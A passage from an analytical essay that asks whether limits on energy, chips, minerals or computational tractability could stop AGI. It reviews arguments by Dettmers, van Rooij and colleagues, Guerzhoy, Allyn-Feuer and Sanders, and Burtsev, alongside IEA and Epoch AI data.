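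Takahashi and Hayashi put the Landauer limit at about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature, and they treat it as a conceptual yardstick "far beyond current hardware". This distance is a problem for the sceptic, because AI would have to become hundreds of millions of times more efficient before the limit could hold it back, and it may not need that much efficiency. Ignoring cooling and other equipment, one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, would run chips like the H100 at a combined peak of 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That equals about 1.4 million brains at Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, or about one brain at 10^21 FLOP/s.

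### Can people build what evolution grew?

The human brain runs on 20 watts, so physics permits general intelligence at that power, but this doesn't mean people can build a machine that achieves it. Bacteria a thousandth of a millimetre long can copy themselves, for example, but nobody has built a self-copying machine of that size from scratch.

Tim Dettmers made this objection in comments on the forum LessWrong when he was a doctoral student at the University of Washington and a visiting researcher at Facebook's AI laboratory. He argued that the brain packs far more computing into its volume than any classical (non-quantum) computer ever will. He said a silicon copy would overheat, and that nobody could make one even with perfect cooling. According to Dettmers, manufacturers of three-dimensional memory already lose so many chips to defects when they add a few layers that the product is barely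 profitable, and their tools are close to physical limits.

Heat is a real obstacle to stacking chips. An H100 gives off 700 watts from about 8 square centimetres of silicon, or nearly 90 watts per square centimetre. If a hundred such layers were stacked and all the heat left through the top, nearly 9,000 watts would have to cross each square centimetre, compared with about 6,300 at the surface of the Sun.

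Dettmers also rejected the idea of building a brain out of living tissue. He thought this would require understanding the brain at the level of single proteins, which researchers are unlikely to achieve because their instruments are too large to measure so many tiny, tightly packed parts. This part of his case is weaker. He may be right that engineers will never design a brain protein by protein, but growing one would not require that. Brewers made beer for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was, and biologists grow living neurons in dishes by relying on the cells' own machinery.

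Dettmers's argument about silicon matters only if the machine has to be as compact and energy-efficient as a brain, and a data centre can be larger and use more power. Dettmers anticipated this reply. He argued that adding more chips brings less and less, because signals cannot travel faster than light and networks between chips scale badly. In his experience, doubling the number of processors sometimes doubled the training time. He allowed for a further hundredfold gain in capability at most, with better network designs adding another factor of 10 to 100 at best. He saw quantum computers as the only real possibility for reaching AGI, and predicted that it would never arrive if they did not work for AI.

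Whether those gains are enough depends on how much computing a brain does. If it does 10^15 FLOP/s, a single current chip already matches the brain in raw arithmetic, and the limits on clusters hardly matter. If it does 10^21, those limits could be decisive. Dettmers's claim that artificial general intelligence will never be built therefore depends on a figure near the top of the range Carlsmith considered, and on nobody finding software that does the same work with less computing.

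His definition of AGI is also demanding. It requires a system to answer like a competent person and make no "silly" mistakes. He said he would roughly agree with a less sceptical forecaster in the same discussion if AGI could make such mistakes and only had to solve problems better than people on average. He accepted that machines might surpass people in many respects while remaining very different from them. A reader who would call such a machine AGI could accept everything he says about brain-like hardware and still expect AGI.

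In reply to the commenter, hippke raised another weakness in the existence argument. A child starts with a genome that holds about 700 megabytes of information, which evolution took millions of years to accumulate. Nobody knows how much of a person's intelligence comes from the genome rather than from 20 years of learning. If the 3.5 MWh covers only the learning, the total energy needed could be vastly higher.

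How much higher depends on which energy is counted. The commenter guessed that evolution had used "many exajoules", and an exajoule is about 280 million MWh. If photosynthetic organisms captured about 100 terawatts throughout the 500 million years or so in which animals have had nervous systems, they captured about 1.6 × 10^30 joules in total. At its present rate, the world would need some 15 billion years to generate that much electricity. Nearly all of this energy went into leaves, muscle and staying warm, so the total is a very loose upper limit on the energy evolution used to produce brains.

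The commenter replied that the energy evolution used is irrelevant to the physical limit. Writing 700 megabytes into a blank memory at about 10^−21 joules per bit would take only 6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), however long it took to find out what to write. This answers a claim about physics but not one about how much energy engineers will have to use, since they do not yet know what to write either.

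Still, engineers have advantages that evolution lacked. They can study brains that already work, plan several changes together, and train their systems on what people have written. Birds took many millions of years to evolve, but people needed only decades of experiments to build a working fixed-wing aeroplane. The resources evolution used would be a lower limit on N only if people had to repeat the whole search blindly.

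### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. If learning to behave like a person is that hard, even a much larger supply of chips and energy would make no practical difference.

A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n^3 steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would take about 40,000 years to run the second method, and every increase of one in n would double the time.

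Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. From these examples, Dr. Ingenia has to produce a program of limited size that behaves in a human-like way. The conditions are generous:

- The examples contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia can draw them without bias.
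- Any method is allowed, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that would do the job exists and fits within the size limit.
- Dr. Ingenia has to succeed only some of the time, and the program only has to do somewhat better than chance.

For instance, if there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people would show ten of them in a given situation, a random choice is human-like 1 per cent of the time. The program has to beat that rate by a margin that does not shrink too fast as situations get more complex.

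The proof works by contradiction. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed that a certain puzzle is intractable. The solver gets a source of examples labelled 0 or 1 and must decide whether some small program predicts every label correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behaviour. Someone could run it on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did clearly better than chance, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr. Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

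Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems made in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, even in a single substantial capacity such as language. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human only in lax tests. They argue directly against the claim that AGI is inevitable and near, but they also say that people cannot plausibly rebuild human cognition by engineering, which is close to saying that AGI will never be built.

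In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the flaw in van Rooij and colleagues' proof lies in its examples. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof gives it examples from the puzzle, which can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those examples. The contradiction requires a method that can learn from every such source, which is a far harder task. Computer scientists already knew that no fast method can do that, but it doesn't follow that no fast method can learn human behaviour.

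Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels of the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection. No step changes, because the mathematics contains nothing specific to people. The proof would then show that computers cannot feasibly learn to label those photographs, but they have done so successfully since 2012. The same steps would show that no computer can feasibly learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is a trivial task.

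Human behaviour has a lot of structure that the proof leaves out. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have regularities that suitable networks are built to exploit. The puzzle's source might generate its labels with a cryptographic function designed so that nobody can work backwards from its output, but people do not normally behave that way.

Guerzhoy sees serious obstacles to a better proof that avoids this problem. A mathematician would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and account for the built-in preferences of learning methods, some of which may suit human behaviour particularly well. One possible repair uses the fact that people with pen and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, so their behaviour may include tasks that are hard to learn. But those tasks could become much easier to learn if the training examples included the intermediate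 steps. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved AGI infeasible, and does not claim to have proved it feasible. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published their paper.

His objection seems to me decisive against the proof as it stands, and everyday experience with language models supports it. When these models continue a human sentence, they pick words a person might use far more often than random choice would, and the theorem only requires beating chance by a modest margin. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that such systems still go wrong in exponentially many situations. That might be true, but the theorem cannot establish it unless the theorem applies to human behaviour in particular.

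Even a repaired theorem would not provide a value for N. Results of this kind describe how fast the required resources grow as situations become more complex, but people cope with situations of limited complexity. The sceptic would still need to work out the resources required at the human level and show that nobody could ever supply them.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), a later paper, returns to evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable for any physical process, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or P ≠ NP, a widely held conjecture on which results like this one depend, is false. Both options are awkward for someone who believes the theorem applies to the real world. A sceptic could reply that the unlikely event must already have happened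 wherever people exist to discuss the question. That reply is consistent, but it assumes a great deal of luck in order to defend a theorem that has a simpler fault.

### Ten probabilities for 2043

Another way to argue that the requirement is high is to list everything that has to go right by a certain date. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, gives such a list. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. This is a much higher bar than the usual definition of AGI, which covers only cognitive work.

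| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability, if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and make them in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
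| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4 per cent. Only two of them, for the cost of running AGI and the supply of chips and power, are about material resources. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had set both at 100 per cent, the total would still have been only 0.4 ÷ (0.16 × 0.46), or about 5.4 per cent. Also removing the step about robots, which brings the definition closer to cognitive work alone, raises the total to 9 per cent. Resource limits account for a large part of their pessimism, but the other steps alone would keep the forecast low.

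Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any list of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80 per cent each give about 11 per cent, and a forecaster can always lower the result by splitting a step in two and forgetting to raise the probability of each half. They answer that their steps allow for different routes to AGI, and that each probability already assumes success in the steps before it. For example, they expect far more chip factories and power stations if the world is on its way to AGI than otherwise.

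It is hard to make that adjustment large enough when two steps depend on the same unknown, as both resource steps do on how much computing AGI needs. If it needs little, it will be cheap to run and the chip industry will have little trouble supplying it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI needs little computing and an 80 per cent chance that it needs a lot. Each step has a 90 per cent chance of success in the first case and a 5 per cent chance in the second. Considered alone, each step has a 22 per cent chance, and multiplying the two gives about 5 per cent. The true chance that both succeed is 0.2 × 0.9^2 + 0.8 × 0.05^2, or about 16 per cent. Once the cost step has succeeded, the right figure for the second step is about 75 per cent, not 22. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made a correction of this kind to reach their 46 per cent, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was large enough.

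Their cost step rests on an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. They gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would need computing power within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's. Even the bottom of that range, about 10^16 FLOP/s, is above the 10^15 that Carlsmith thought was more likely than not to be enough.

Suppose a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s rents for $2.50 an hour. An AGI that needs 10^15 FLOP/s would then cost a tenth of the $25 limit, while one that needs 10^21 would cost $2.5 million an hour. Better chips could not bring that down to $25 by 2043 if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that hardware will improve by no more than about a factor of 100 within 15 years. If Carlsmith is right, hardware was already good enough when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote. A reader who prefers Carlsmith's figure might raise the probability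 of the cost step to 80 per cent and of the chip step to 90, which would lift the total probability to about 4 per cent.

Since 2023, hardware has improved at roughly the pace they expected. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, performs about 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at the same precision on 1,000 watts. That is 1.6 times as much computing per watt after about two years. At that rate, efficiency would rise about 34-fold in 15 years, within their limit of 100. The other half of the cost step, how much computing AGI needs, remains open because there is no agreement that any system yet meets their definition.

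The step about chips and power looks less doubtful than it did. They had thought that if AGI needed about a billion silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, the investment would be nearly impossible, especially with uncertain returns, but that about 100,000 wafers would be easy. Companies have since planned to spend on a scale that few people expected in 2023. If all of the nearly $7 trillion in McKinsey's estimate went on chips at $30,000 each, with 60 chips to a wafer, it would buy about 4 million wafers. That is 40 times as many as the 100,000 but only 0.4 per cent of a billion, so even this spending would not be enough if AGI needs a billion wafers.

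Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described AGI as possible and even likely, and they expected the odds of transformative AGI to be substantially higher after 2043. They did not offer their forecast as an argument that AGI will never be built.

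## Can electricity, chips or minerals run short enough to stop AI?

However much computing general intelligence turns out to need, AI development depends directly on electricity, chips and minerals. A lasting shortage of any one of them could therefore satisfy both of the resource argument's first two premises. Most of the shortages that developers complain about today are shortages of flow, meaning the rate of supply, and they would have to last to support the claim that general intelligence will never be built.

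### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the most widely used figures. Its report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, and projects about 950 TWh for 2030. The 2025 consumption is equivalent to a constant draw of 55 gigawatts (GW) and was slightly more than 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. That share would rise to around 3 per cent by 2030.

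These totals cover all data centres, including those that handle e-mail and video streaming. AI-focused data centres would use about 465 of the 950 TWh in 2030, or roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. Because this share is so small, developers could get much more electricity by outbidding other buyers. World demand grew by 3 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. That increase, roughly 900 TWh, was nearly twice what all data centres used.

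Data-centre operators can also afford to pay more for electricity than most industries. Spencer and Singh estimate that a cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, including the computers. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, using one kilowatt continuously costs $877 a year, or about $4,400 over five years. If the price of electricity doubled, the five-year cost of building and powering the centre would rise by about 9 per cent. Higher prices would threaten an aluminium smelter, which spends a large part of its budget on electricity, long before they threatened an AI company.

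Wires and turbines are harder to get quickly than energy is. Spencer and Singh report waits of two to three years for transformers, around five years for gas turbines and, in many places, five to ten years for a grid connection. New transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the IEA. Because of these delays, Spencer and Singh kept their 2030 demand projection close to the one the IEA had published a year earlier, even though planned investment had risen sharply. They think demand could exceed their projections after 2030, once manufacturers have caught up.

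Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait by generating their own electricity from gas. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article, puts the proposed capacity at 70 GW worldwide, of which only 5.6 GW is under construction. Spencer and Singh calculate that a site without a grid connection would need 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than it uses, so that it can keep running when a generator fails. Its owner would also have to wait for turbines.

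### The pause in Texas

Texas has a particularly long queue of projects waiting for a grid connection. By December 2024, companies had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to connect about 63 GW of large new loads, around three-quarters of it for data centres. Spencer and Singh report that the queue reached 130 GW four months later and more than 230 GW by January 2026. The highest demand the Texas grid has ever met is 85 GW. Many of the projects will never be built, partly because developers apply for more connections than they intend to use, but ERCOT still has to study the effect of each one.

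The pause on grid approvals for data centres in Texas is a political limit, because the state has as much gas, wind and sunshine as before. It also has a physical cause, the queue for grid connections, which means officials have to decide who pays for new lines and who loses power when supply is tight.

Developers can build elsewhere, though. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists sites identified from satellite images, permits and company announcements. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is the third largest now operating, at about 824 megawatts (MW). The five largest planned sites are all outside Texas, in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee.

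Spencer and Singh report that Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has since invited applications for another 200 MW. Meanwhile, developers have proposed many projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, especially in neighbouring Malaysia. Like the pause around Dublin, Singapore's restriction changed where and when companies built.

A sceptic might answer that such pauses could spread, because people everywhere worry that data centres will raise their bills. Opposition in the United States blocked or delayed 20 projects worth an estimated $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. But at least 37 states offered data centres tax incentives that year, so governments were still competing to attract them.

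### The energy of one training run

Estimating the energy used in training from the amount of compute requires a few assumptions about chips. An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, puts peak demand at 1,700 watts per chip when its share of cooling and other equipment is included. No chip works at full speed throughout a training run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s in 72 days, about 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical maximum over that time.

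On the same assumptions, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twelve times the size of Llama's, would need

5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds,

and the energy would be

1.25 × 10^12 s × 1,700 W ≈ 2.1 × 10^15 joules, or 590 gigawatt-hours.

The training run would use about 590 million kilowatt-hours, or about 0.12 per cent of what the world's data centres used in 2025. The brains of about 170,000 people use the same amount in their first twenty years. A hundred thousand H100s would finish the run in 145 days while drawing 170 MW. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $59 million, which is well within a large company's means.

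The calculation leaves out failed runs, smaller experiments and the electricity needed to run the finished model. It also assumes a chip from 2022 that draws its peak power throughout, while newer chips do more computation per watt. Meta's Prometheus site had computing capacity equal to about 760,000 H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. At 40 per cent of full speed, it could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 19 days.

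### Why the growth in power has to slow

Electricity looks much more like a limit if AI's demand for it keeps growing at its recent rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) drew on more than 500 systems and found that the performance of the leading ones had doubled every nine months and their power needs every year. Epoch AI calculated that the largest system would need 9 GW in 2030 if this continued.

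In September 2026 the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a capacity of about 946 MW for its computers alone. In the table, that figure doubles every year.

| September | Power of the largest site | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.95 GW | San Diego uses 0.8 GW on average |
| 2029 | 7.6 GW | The largest American power station, Grand Coulee, can produce 6.8 GW |
| 2032 | 61 GW | All the world's data centres averaged 55 GW in 2025 |
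| 2035 | 484 GW | The United States generated 477 GW on average in 2023 |

People who say that AI's electricity use cannot keep growing at its current rate are right. If the trend continued for nine years, one site would use as much electricity as the whole United States generates. Nobody is going to build that, so growth has to slow, probably well before 2035.

The latest plans may already show growth in the size of the largest data centres starting to slow. The largest site in Epoch AI's ranking of planned capacity, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Doubling every year from 946 MW would give about 3,000 MW by then. The gap is weak evidence of a slowdown, because Epoch lists a planned site only after construction has started. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less, so a project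 that has not yet started could still fill the gap.

Existing machines can keep running after growth in computing slows. Suppose the largest site levels off at 10 GW and nobody improves on the H100 chip. The site would hold about 5.9 million H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform 7.4 × 10^28 FLOP every year, about 150 times the training run worked out above. The total computing that developers could have devoted to AGI, S(t), would keep rising as long as somebody maintained the site.

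*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, makes a stronger case for delay. It argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than it does now, around the time developers run out of natural text. If AI has not reached a crucial level of capability by then, repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. The post concludes that AGI might then take decades.

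### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI asked whether developers could keep multiplying training compute by four every year until 2030. It did not address whether they would want to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars it expected this to cost. For each of four possible constraints, Epoch estimated how much of the input would be available in 2030 and calculated the largest training run that amount would allow. It assumed that a run could last two to nine months and that one company could obtain only 10 to 40 per cent of the relevant supply of power or chips.

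| Constraint | Supply that Epoch expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several American sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or other media) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
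| Latency | Depends on delays inside and between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch's estimate for power spread across several sites illustrates the method. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW, which Epoch expected to grow by 15 per cent a year to reach 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary services would need about 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of this and used 80 per cent of its share for one training run, the run would have about 8 GW. Varying these growth rates and starting figures gives the range in the table.

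Latency, the least familiar of the constraints, limits how many steps a training run can complete in a given time. Developers train a model on one batch of data at a time, adjusting the model after each batch. Each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order and then back again, which takes some minimum time however many chips share the work. Larger batches reduce the number of steps needed, but beyond a certain size, making them larger adds little to what the model learns. If each step took at least one second, a run of 100 days could have no more than 8.64 million steps.

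Epoch AI concluded that training runs of around 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be possible by 2030, about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. Such a run would need 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 but only about 200 times as much power, or 6 GW, because Epoch expected chips to be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the work done per watt, and runs to last three times as long. It expected power to limit training first, followed by the supply of chips.

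The power part of the forecast has held up so far. Epoch had said that sites of 1 to 5 GW were likely by 2030. In November 2026, its ranking put the site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.04 GW, so developers reached the bottom of the range more than three years early. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

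Chip supply also seems roughly on course. Customers had received the equivalent of about 15 million H100s by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub*. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total in use grew at that rate, it would reach 250 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2028. A company that controlled 40 per cent of them would have the 100 million in Epoch's central estimate for one training run. A company with only 10 per cent of the supply would get there in the middle of 2030.

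The constraints have come in a different order than Epoch AI expected. In 2025, makers of AI chips were short of capacity for packaging, the stage that joins processors to memory and encloses them. By early 2026 they were short of memory. Companies' willingness to spend, which the study left open, has been less of a problem. Large technology companies' capital expenditure passed $400 billion in 2025, and Spencer and Singh expected it to rise another 75 per cent in 2026. That would use almost all the cash these companies generate, so they are borrowing more, and investors have become warier. In August 2026 Epoch still thought financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

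A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 21 million H100s running for nine months at 40 per cent of full speed using 16-bit numbers, or 11 million using 8-bit. The largest site that Epoch AI projected for the start of 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s. Developers would need several such sites working together, or much larger ones by 2030. If they fell short by a factor of ten, they would be about 20 months behind a trend of fourfold growth a year.

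### Memory and chip factories

AI chips need a special kind of memory that passes data to the processor very quickly. Spencer and Singh report that a leading processor system had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Factories could not expand that fast. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'.

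AI takes nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory, so AI companies have few other users to outbid for it, but they can outbid buyers of ordinary memory for factory space. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so phones and laptops give up about three gigabytes for each one AI gains. Developers can also halve the memory that a model's numbers need by storing them with half as many bits. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, and Spencer and Singh expect the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

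Some analysts think current production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year. That limit is binding, but it still allows enough servers each year for about 24 sites the size of New Carlisle. A developer that obtained a fifth of one year's servers would have 5 GW, which Epoch AI considered enough for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP with the chips it expected in 2030.

The factories that make the processors are even harder to replace. Taiwan and South Korea produce most of the world's advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. A war over Taiwan could set AI back by years. In ordinary conditions, however, AI companies can usually outbid phone and laptop makers, which use many of the same advanced wafers.

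American export controls restrict China's access to the best chips, and Huawei has built a data centre in Inner Mongolia with its own Ascend chips instead. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That is a severe handicap in a race between countries, but the site's capacity would have been near the world record in 2024.

A shortage also affects AI companies less if they can take computing power from other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even if chip factories had stopped expanding that year, the three companies together could have tripled their use by taking capacity from others. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Such a shortage would make AI more expensive for ordinary customers,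 but a developer could still reserve computers for training.

### Copper, gallium, helium and water

Copper carries electricity through data centres and the grids that supply them, and the IEA lists it among the inputs that may hinder data-centre expansion. As a rough rule, a data centre needs 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity. Adding 25 GW of capacity a year, the most that memory production allows, would take 750,000 tonnes annually, a little over 3 per cent of the roughly 23 million tonnes that miners produce each year. If the power stations and lines that supply the data centres needed as much again, the share would still be below 7 per cent.

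A megawatt of AI data centre costs $40 million to $50 million. The 30 tonnes of copper in it cost $360,000 at $12,000 a tonne, which is less than 1 per cent of the total. If the price of copper rose tenfold, the data centre would cost about 7 per cent more. Long before that, builders would switch to aluminium for many of the cables, and they can also raise the voltage so that thinner wires deliver the same power. A new copper mine often takes more than fifteen years from discovery to production. That is a serious problem for electrifying cars and heating, but AI companies would be among the last buyers to go without copper.

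Gallium is a more awkward case, because China refines nearly all of it and has used export controls as a bargaining tool. Manufacturers use gallium in some power electronics and optical links, but processors are mostly silicon. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that trade restrictions have already affected the minerals that data centres need for advanced power electronics. Nobody publishes a reliable figure for AI's share of gallium use. Even if it reached 10 per cent by 2030 and exports stopped, data-centre builders could return to silicon or use silicon carbide in the power electronics, though the equipment would be less efficient or more expensive.

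The supply of gallium is small because few refineries collect it. It occurs in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, at roughly 50 grams per tonne. The more than 400 million tonnes of bauxite mined each year contain at least 20,000 tonnes of gallium, but the world produces less than 1,000. Refineries could recover only part of the rest, and adding the equipment might take a few years. There is far more gallium in the ground than AI needs, so the danger is a sudden interruption in supply.

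Such an interruption happened to the helium supply in 2026. Chipmakers use the gas to cool equipment and keep it free of contamination, and Spencer and Singh say nothing else matches it for advanced chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until attacks during the conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants, and for a time roughly all of that supply was lost. Taiwan and South Korea had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf.

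Chipmakers kept working by using their helium stocks and buying from other countries. Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of the AI chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI. Advanced chips take months to manufacture, so factories must have worked on many of these after the attacks. Some companies may still have run short, but Broadcom's shipments suggest that a lack of helium was not about to stop AI.

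Chipmaking as a whole, including chips for AI, uses perhaps a fifth of the world's helium. That leaves chipmakers room to outbid other buyers, such as people who fill balloons, and some welders can use argon instead. Chip factories can also capture and reuse helium. New supply takes several years to develop, because producers usually separate helium from natural gas at large plants. A loss of supply that outlasted stockpiles would have been a better test of this limit.

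The amount of water that data centres could use for cooling follows from physics. Evaporating a litre of water carries away about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing one kilowatt-hour takes 1.5 litres. If all the world's data centres used evaporation to remove all the heat from 950 TWh in 2030, they would need

9.5 × 10^11 kWh × 1.5 litres ≈ 1.4 × 10^12 litres, or 1.4 cubic kilometres.

People withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, mostly for farming, so the share would be less than 0.04 per cent, and AI would account for about half of that. Power stations use more water to generate the electricity, and chip factories add a smaller amount. A hundred chip factories each using 37 million litres a day, the figure given earlier for one facility, would need about 1.35 cubic kilometres a year.

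Water can be a good reason to refuse a particular data centre, but it is not much of a limit on AI as a whole. Water is hard to move to a dry town, so a data centre there can harm its neighbours. Operators can reduce their use of fresh water by cooling the machines with treated sewage, or with a closed loop and fans, which takes more electricity but very little water. They can choose either method when they design a site, whereas a new reservoir may take a decade.

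### A model in which hardware delays AGI

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, the AI researcher Mikhail Burtsev models how a physical shortage could hold back AGI. The paper is mainly about what happens when AI helps to do the research that produces better AI, and whether each improvement makes the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder. In one part, Burtsev supposes that the software is ready before there is enough hardware to run it.

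Capability in the model starts at 0 today and approaches a limit of 1. Burtsev places AGI at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence, which would perform substantially better than AGI on the same tests, at 0.8. Better software can raise capability in principle, but people can use a given level only if the available infrastructure supplies the computing it requires. He measures physical headroom on the date when the software for AGI is ready:

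F = compute that the infrastructure can supply ÷ compute that AGI requires.

F is the ratio of what the infrastructure can supply to what AGI requires. If F is 8, hardware delays neither AGI nor superintelligence. If F is 2, AGI arrives on schedule, but hardware delays superintelligence. If F is 0.75, hardware delays both.

The length of the delay depends on how fast the infrastructure grows. Burtsev sets the growth rate at 0.25 a year, which comes to about 28 per cent annually with continuous compounding. With a headroom of 0.75, capacity catches up with the AGI requirement after

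ln(1 ÷ 0.75) ÷ 0.25 ≈ 1.15 years,

or about 14 months. If hardware supplied only a thousandth of what AGI requires, the same formula would give a delay of nearly 28 years. At the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured in new AI computing capacity, the two delays would shrink to about four months and seven and a half years.

Burtsev makes clear that nearly all of the numbers are assumptions. He chose the growth rate, the thresholds for AGI and superintelligence, and the three values of headroom as illustrations. He also assumed that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as AGI, and that an improvement takes half a year to speed up later research. Nobody has measured how strongly AI speeds up its own development in the way the model requires, or how quickly the remaining research gets harder.

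Only expert surveys tie Burtsev's analysis to actual dates. He used them to place AGI in 2050, 24 years from now, if AI does not speed up its own development. In the scenario he uses to study hardware, AI's help brings the date forward to about 13 years from now, not counting any delay from shortages. He presents these dates as consequences of his assumptions, not forecasts.

The model may understate the delay because, in it, software progress continues at full speed while hardware falls behind. Researchers need computers for their experiments, so a shortage would probably slow software progress too. Burtsev acknowledges that computing power can affect the pace of research but leaves this out of the model to isolate the other effect.

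In this model, a shortage could permanently prevent AGI only if infrastructure stopped growing, or shrank, while F was still below 1. Better algorithms would also have to fail to reduce the computing that AGI requires by enough to close the gap.

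## Can chips and algorithms keep getting more efficient?

If supplies of power and chips stopped growing, developers could still make progress by getting more computing from each watt and more capability from each calculation. A sceptic who argues from limited supply has to show that these gains are ending too. Tim Dettmers, whose older forum comments about brain-like hardware appear above, has made the strongest case that they are. By December 2025 he was an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, known for methods that let large models run in little memory.

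### Dettmers's case that the gains are ending

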